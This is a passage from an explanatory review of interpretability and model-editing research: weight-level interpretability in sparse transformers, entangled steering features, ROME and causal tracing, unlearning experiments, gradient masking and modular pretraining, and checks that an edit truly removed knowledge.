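Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters in any text, rather than in chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. A rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions, which excluded very broad rules.

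The researchers tested each rule on ten new samples of text. In Gao's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled had a rule that reliably passed. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a rule that passed.

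Sparse training makes single weights much easier to interpret, but most remain unexplained even in models built to be interpretable. Some of the unexplained weights have so little effect that measurement noise may hide their function, and others may have a short rule that the language model failed to find. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it contributes.

### Steering one feature can move several concepts

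Even when researchers find features that look separate, they may not be able to change them separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, an ACL conference paper, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with generated sentences whose tense (past or present), voice (active or passive), sentiment and subject area were known. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activity from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for features that matched these concepts.

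The features were well separated by the usual measures. Most helped to predict only one concept, although capturing a concept fully generally took about ten features. One would therefore expect that changing a feature might affect its own concept too little, but would not affect other concepts.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered the models by fixing a feature at an artificial level while the model was running. They set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest normal activity and used probes on the last layer to measure how every concept changed. They divided the intended change by the sum of the changes in all the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, although each one may be small.

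When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate results, so interactions between the features did not cause these side effects. Suppose that a science feature raises the score for science by 3 and the score for positive sentiment by 1, while a sentiment feature raises positive sentiment by 2. Steering both raises positive sentiment by 3, which is what we would expect if the features did not interact. But steering the science feature still changes the sentiment as well as the subject.

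The finding is a reason for caution about studies that use a lack of overlap as evidence of modules. Two entirely separate sets of components can still affect the same behaviour, so showing that they are independent requires intervening on them and measuring several behaviours. The experiment has limits, since it covers only four concepts in artificial sentences and uses very strong steering. Some side effects may also reflect real patterns in language, since scientific prose uses the passive more than most writing does.

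### Explaining everything or explaining enough

Some interpretability researchers want to reverse engineer whole networks. The princess example is a good reason to try, because it shows that an explanation of one behaviour can be accurate in every test researchers thought of and still leave out most of what determines the answer. A complete account would also let people predict failures on inputs nobody has tried, as the bracket circuit did on a small scale. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build such an account gradually by joining explanations of different texts. These explanations won't contradict each other if the parts that are unnecessary for one text have no effect on it in any combination. Their decomposition may not yet be robust enough for this.

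The main argument for partial explanations is that complete ones are too expensive. Gao and colleagues think this applies to understanding one of the most capable models across all its training data. They suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to the large one, only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of requests. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen set of texts. Gao's team considers it possible that large models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case only partial explanations may be possible.

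The kind of explanation needed depends on the claim it has to support. An ablation and a few controls are enough to show that a certain part helps the model choose "her", and the six-part explanation would meet that standard. It would not be enough to show that a model has no other way of producing a dangerous answer, because that requires accounting for every pathway that could lead to the answer, including those that are normally suppressed.

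One compromise is to describe the same model at several levels of detail. Bushnaq and colleagues propose ranking the model's parts by how much they affect the output, so that a reader could start with a few and add more until the description was accurate enough. For complex behaviour, the accurate descriptions would probably be far too long for a person to read. Gao and colleagues expect that people will need AI systems to interpret circuits of that size. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have already used a language model in a similar way, to write and test rules for single weights.

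## Can one part be changed without disturbing the rest?

With a little further training, developers can often change a model's answers about an outdated fact, somebody's phone number or a dangerous technique, even if they don't fully understand the network. Changing nothing else is harder, so these edits also test how tangled the network is.

### What a clean edit requires

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and someone wants to change its answer to "Paris". The edited model should answer "Paris" however the question is worded. It should also change answers that depend on the city, for example by placing the tower in France. Its unrelated behaviour should stay the same, so it should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Unlearning means removing a chosen piece of knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. It has similar requirements,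 except that no new answer replaces the old one.

A targeted behavior is harder to change when more than one mechanism produces it. Suppose one mechanism supplies "Seattle" when the model completes a sentence, and another supplies it when the model answers a multiple-choice question. Editing only the first leaves the multiple-choice answer unchanged. If both mechanisms work on every question and each adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", deleting one still leaves "Seattle" ahead of any city that scores less than 4. Other components can also make up part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

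Entangled mechanisms make it hard to change one part of a network without affecting others. If the weights that encode the Space Needle's location in Seattle also help encode a nearby museum's location, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris may move the museum there too.

Editing one fact in a model can update the facts that depend on it only if the model shares some structure between them. A single edit is enough if the model works out a tower's country, currency and climate from one record of its location, but not if it has memorised each answer separately. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these further updates and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites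 work by Baser and colleagues on predicting ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

An obvious way to edit a fact is to first find where the model stores it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for that place using causal tracing. They had a model complete a sentence about the Space Needle and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tower's name, which usually made the model complete the sentence wrongly. They then repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activity at one layer and one position in the sentence. If this made the right answer more likely, that place carried information about the fact.

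For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's activity at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers contributed much more there than attention did, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject.

Their editing method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of an MLP layer's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory. The subject's name produces a key **k**, and the layer returns the value *W***k**. To make the key **k**\* return a new value **v**\*, ROME adds a rank-one matrix that disturbs other keys as little as possible. It follows from their formula that the value for any other key **k** changes by

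(**v**\* − *W***k**\*) × (**k**\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**) / (**k**\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**\*),

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject whose key does not overlap with it. If we ignore *C* and take two keys of equal length 60 degrees apart, the other subject receives half of the change. So the more the keys overlap, the larger the side effects.

In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this success does not confirm that tracing had found the right place. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

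The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the average success was 99%, and edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there. Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task, including one designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results then had some relation to success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

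An edit can work away from where the fact seems to be stored, because a layer that adds enough to the residual stream in favour of "Paris" will outweigh whatever another layer adds for "Seattle". Such an edit would be a patch, and we can't tell a patch from a real replacement by a high success score alone.

### Planting knowledge in a known place

Causal tracing might have pointed to the wrong layers. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose which weights would store the knowledge. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about invented authors. For the authors to be unlearned later, training changed only the output weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons. The researchers then ran each of four unlearning methods twice, once changing only these weights and once changing only the output weights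 of a different random 10% of neurons.

Editing the right weights gave no clear advantage over editing the wrong ones. With one method on the larger model, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the right weights and 0.625 for the wrong ones. No difference was close to statistically significant for any method on either model. The researchers also trained each set of weights to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten, and the wrong weights did this about as well as the right ones.

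A network evidently has many ways to stop giving an answer. But these scores were measured right after unlearning, and knowledge that a model no longer expresses can come back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *LACUNA*. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget people from three of the groups.

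Precise unlearning should mainly change the weights of those three groups. The researchers scored precision as the probability that a random weight from these groups showed a stronger sign of the edit than a random weight from elsewhere, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses very well. A method given a list of the right weights in advance scored 0.915.

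The researchers tested whether the email addresses would return by training the models briefly on other people's details and then asking about each forgotten person 200 times. The method with the list leaked the fewest addresses, but it was no better than the best existing method at protecting numerical details such as phone numbers. The two methods also had different training objectives, so the list may not explain the whole advantage for email addresses. Lee's experiment is easier to interpret because it changed only the location.

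### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

Which step of the calculation an edit changes may matter more than which exact weights it changes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract it and turn it into an answer. They argued that tracing methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select the extracting components, so edits guided by those methods leave the fact in the model.

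They tested this by editing three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model linked to 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They edited as many parameters in these layers as in the components that tracing selected.

Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining restored as much as 63% of the old answers after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits based on tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

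These results are compatible with Lee's. Lee and colleagues chose both sets of weights at random from the MLP layers of the whole model, so both sets probably included many weights in the lookup layers. Their experiment compared different weights at the same stages of the calculation, while Guo and colleagues compared different stages. However, the relearning test by Guo and colleagues is informative for only one of their tasks. In the others, the models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

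How weights are chosen may still matter in other settings. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reported better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy with a new method for identifying the critical parameters.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Even an edit in the right place can damage other knowledge that shares structure with the target. Researchers had long suspected that such entanglement makes unlearning harder, but they had tested this only by varying the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both the same and varied the model.

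They did so with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It is a form of gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts of a network learn from which data, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method reserves a small part of the network for one subject, in this case biology. In each of the network's 16 layers, the biology part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

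| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Whole network | Biology part only |
| A random tenth of other articles | Everything except the biology part | Everything except the biology part |
| All remaining articles | Whole network | Whole network |

The biology part therefore absorbs biological knowledge, and the rest of the network learns to do without it. Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it and used masking only to vary the entanglement. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. They applied masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

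To check that the models differed, the researchers compared the final layer's activity on biology with its activity on other subjects. By all three statistical measures, the two grew further apart with more masking, and the largest change came between 40% and 60%. Activity on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are close to biology, also moved away from activity on the remaining subjects, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did.

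The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the error on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on other subjects keeps their error low.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their starting values.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activity on biology texts in random directions and holds the activity on other texts in place.

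The damage was compared at the point where unlearning had raised the error on biology by 0.4, which means the model typically gave the right next word fragment about two-thirds of its former probability.

| Method | Damage to other subjects without masking, compared with the most disentangled models | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
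| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The evidence was clearest with WGA, where the three models with the most masking formed one group and the three with the least formed another, as they had in the measurements of entanglement. With WDR, the differences were small enough that the margins of error overlapped. RMU did so little damage in any model that a fourfold reduction makes little practical difference. The model with 20% masking was also an exception under RMU, doing about as well as the most disentangled models.

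### What else masking might have changed

Wybitul and colleagues concede that they could not change only entanglement. Masking alters the training procedure, which may affect other properties of the model. For example, it changes where knowledge is located, by concentrating biological knowledge in a small part of the network.

Another factor is how much biology the model has learned before any deletion. When Shilov and colleagues used masking throughout training, their model had learned so little biology before they deleted anything that an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 85% less computation. The most disentangled models in the later experiment may therefore have had less biology knowledge to remove, and an increase of 0.4 in the error may not represent the same loss of knowledge in every model. Ordinary models trained on less biology would be a useful control, since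 they could start with the same error on biology without the masking.

The researchers also trained only one model for each amount of masking. They repeated the unlearning with five random seeds, but this can't show how much two models trained with the same amount of masking would differ. The experiment is still the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. It also gives some support to measuring entanglement from a network's activity, because models whose activity separated the subjects more clearly mostly suffered less damage.

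### Most of the damage is nearby

An average over all other subjects can hide severe damage to a few of them. Dolgova and Stich (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. They trained a network to sort small pictures into 100 classes and then made it forget half of its training pictures of couches. For comparison, they trained a new network without those pictures, since unlearning should ideally leave a network as if it had never seen them.

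The table compares this retrained network with two unlearning methods. One is gradient ascent, which raises the network's error on the forgotten pictures. The other is the local teacher, Dolgova and Stich's own method.

| Accuracy on | Retrained network | Gradient ascent | Local teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All training pictures to be kept | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Couches to be kept | 99.7% | 66.6% | 97.4% |
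| Couches to be forgotten | 47.4% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| New pictures of couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent lowered the network's overall accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on the couch pictures the network should have kept by 33.1 points. The network was then about equally accurate on those pictures and on the couch pictures it should have forgotten. So gradient ascent had made the network worse at recognising couches in general without erasing the particular pictures.

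The retrained network still recognised almost half of the forgotten couch pictures, because it had learned what couches look like from the half it was still trained on. Reducing accuracy on the forgotten pictures to zero would therefore be a mistake, and would probably lower accuracy on similar pictures even more.

Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with a simple linear model. If gradient ascent removes an example **x**<sub>f</sub>, the extra squared error on another example **x**<sub>q</sub> is approximately proportional to

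(**x**<sub>q</sub> · **x**<sub>f</sub>)².

If all examples have length 1, the extra error is 16 times as large for an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten example as for one with a similarity of 0.2. The side effects of a ROME edit depend on overlap in much the same way.

Further training on the retained data helps, but it may repair only the examples it includes. In a similar model of unlearning with random labels, such training returned predictions for the retained examples to what retraining would have produced, but predictions for new examples near the forgotten ones could still be wrong. Dolgova and Stich therefore trained a small "teacher" network on the retained pictures most similar to the forgotten ones, then trained the main network to give the teacher's answers for the forgotten pictures. This restored most of the main network's lost ability to recognise the retained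 couches, though it still recognised new couches less well than the retrained network did.

The experiments used only image classifiers, but language models show similar effects. In Wybitul's models, unlearning biology damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than knowledge of more distant subjects. *UIPE* (2025) found that unlearning a set of facts with gradient ascent also removed some related facts, because the gradients for the two sets overlap. But *UIPE* treats this as useful and tries to remove more of the related knowledge, so the loss is a side effect only if the developer wanted the model to keep that knowledge.

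### Can training keep knowledge separate from the start?

Selective gradient masking was originally meant to keep sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that developers could later delete. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with masking throughout, then set the biology part's weights to zero. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

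The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to match the tested model's error on each group of subjects. A high figure means that the tested model performs poorly on those subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

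Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter and preserved much more knowledge of nearby subjects than the strict filter did. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to a reduction of about 5% in computation. The filters' figures for this loss are negative because their models used the saved computation to train on more general text.

The 38% penalty on nearby subjects is much larger than the weak filter's 7%, so deleting the biology part probably also removed some knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This entanglement makes the network harder to edit, but it need not be a kludge, since these subjects have a lot in common.

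The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture that included biology, the masked model and the model trained with the strict filter each needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's error on biology. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50.

The main drawback is that developers have to choose and label the sensitive subject before training, though they don't have to label every example. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Training on the labelled text had evidently made the Spanish part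 so useful for Spanish that most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text was stored there too. But labels don't help with a danger that nobody foresaw, or with a single fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

These models were small, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a similar method, tested on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as leaving the subject out of training, and the knowledge was hard to restore. In a test with half of the labels missing, the method removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering the training data did.

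A simpler approach trains a model on filtered data and then adds each sensitive subject through a small LoRA adapter. It worked about as well when the labels were complete, but unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with each other when several were active at once. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the modules in its Claude models. It cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

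### What to check before and after an edit

Before editing a model, a developer should decide how it ought to behave afterwards. For unlearning, the ideal comparison is a model that never saw the target data. Training one is practical for small models but usually too expensive for large ones, so the developer needs a list of expected answers instead. The list should include the consequences that ought to follow from the edit and the similar facts that ought to stay the same. The model's internal activity can help identify these similar facts, since the ones it represents most like the target are probably the most likely to be changed by mistake.

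The developer should also look for other mechanisms that produce the same answer, by asking the question in several formats and ablating the candidate components separately and together. If the plan is to edit particular weights, it is worth trying the same edit on an equal number of randomly chosen weights. If both edits work equally well, the success of the planned edit is no evidence that the knowledge is stored in the weights it targets.

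After the edit, these checks would catch most of the failures described above:

- Ask for the target in new wordings and as a multiple-choice question, and ask about its consequences.
- Report the damage to the most similar knowledge separately from the overall average, using examples that played no part in the edit.
- Retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and ask about the other half. If possible, do the same with a model that never learned any of them, because even that model may guess some answers after retraining.
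- Store the weights with less precision, as developers often do to save memory, and repeat the tests. If the model rounds its weights to one decimal place, for example, an edit that moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to survive such rounding.

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) recommend examining a model's parameters as well as its behaviour. If the old answer returns when the parameters are rounded, or if retraining restores it much faster than a model without the knowledge could learn it, the edit probably hid the knowledge without removing it, and the developer should assume that the model still contains it.
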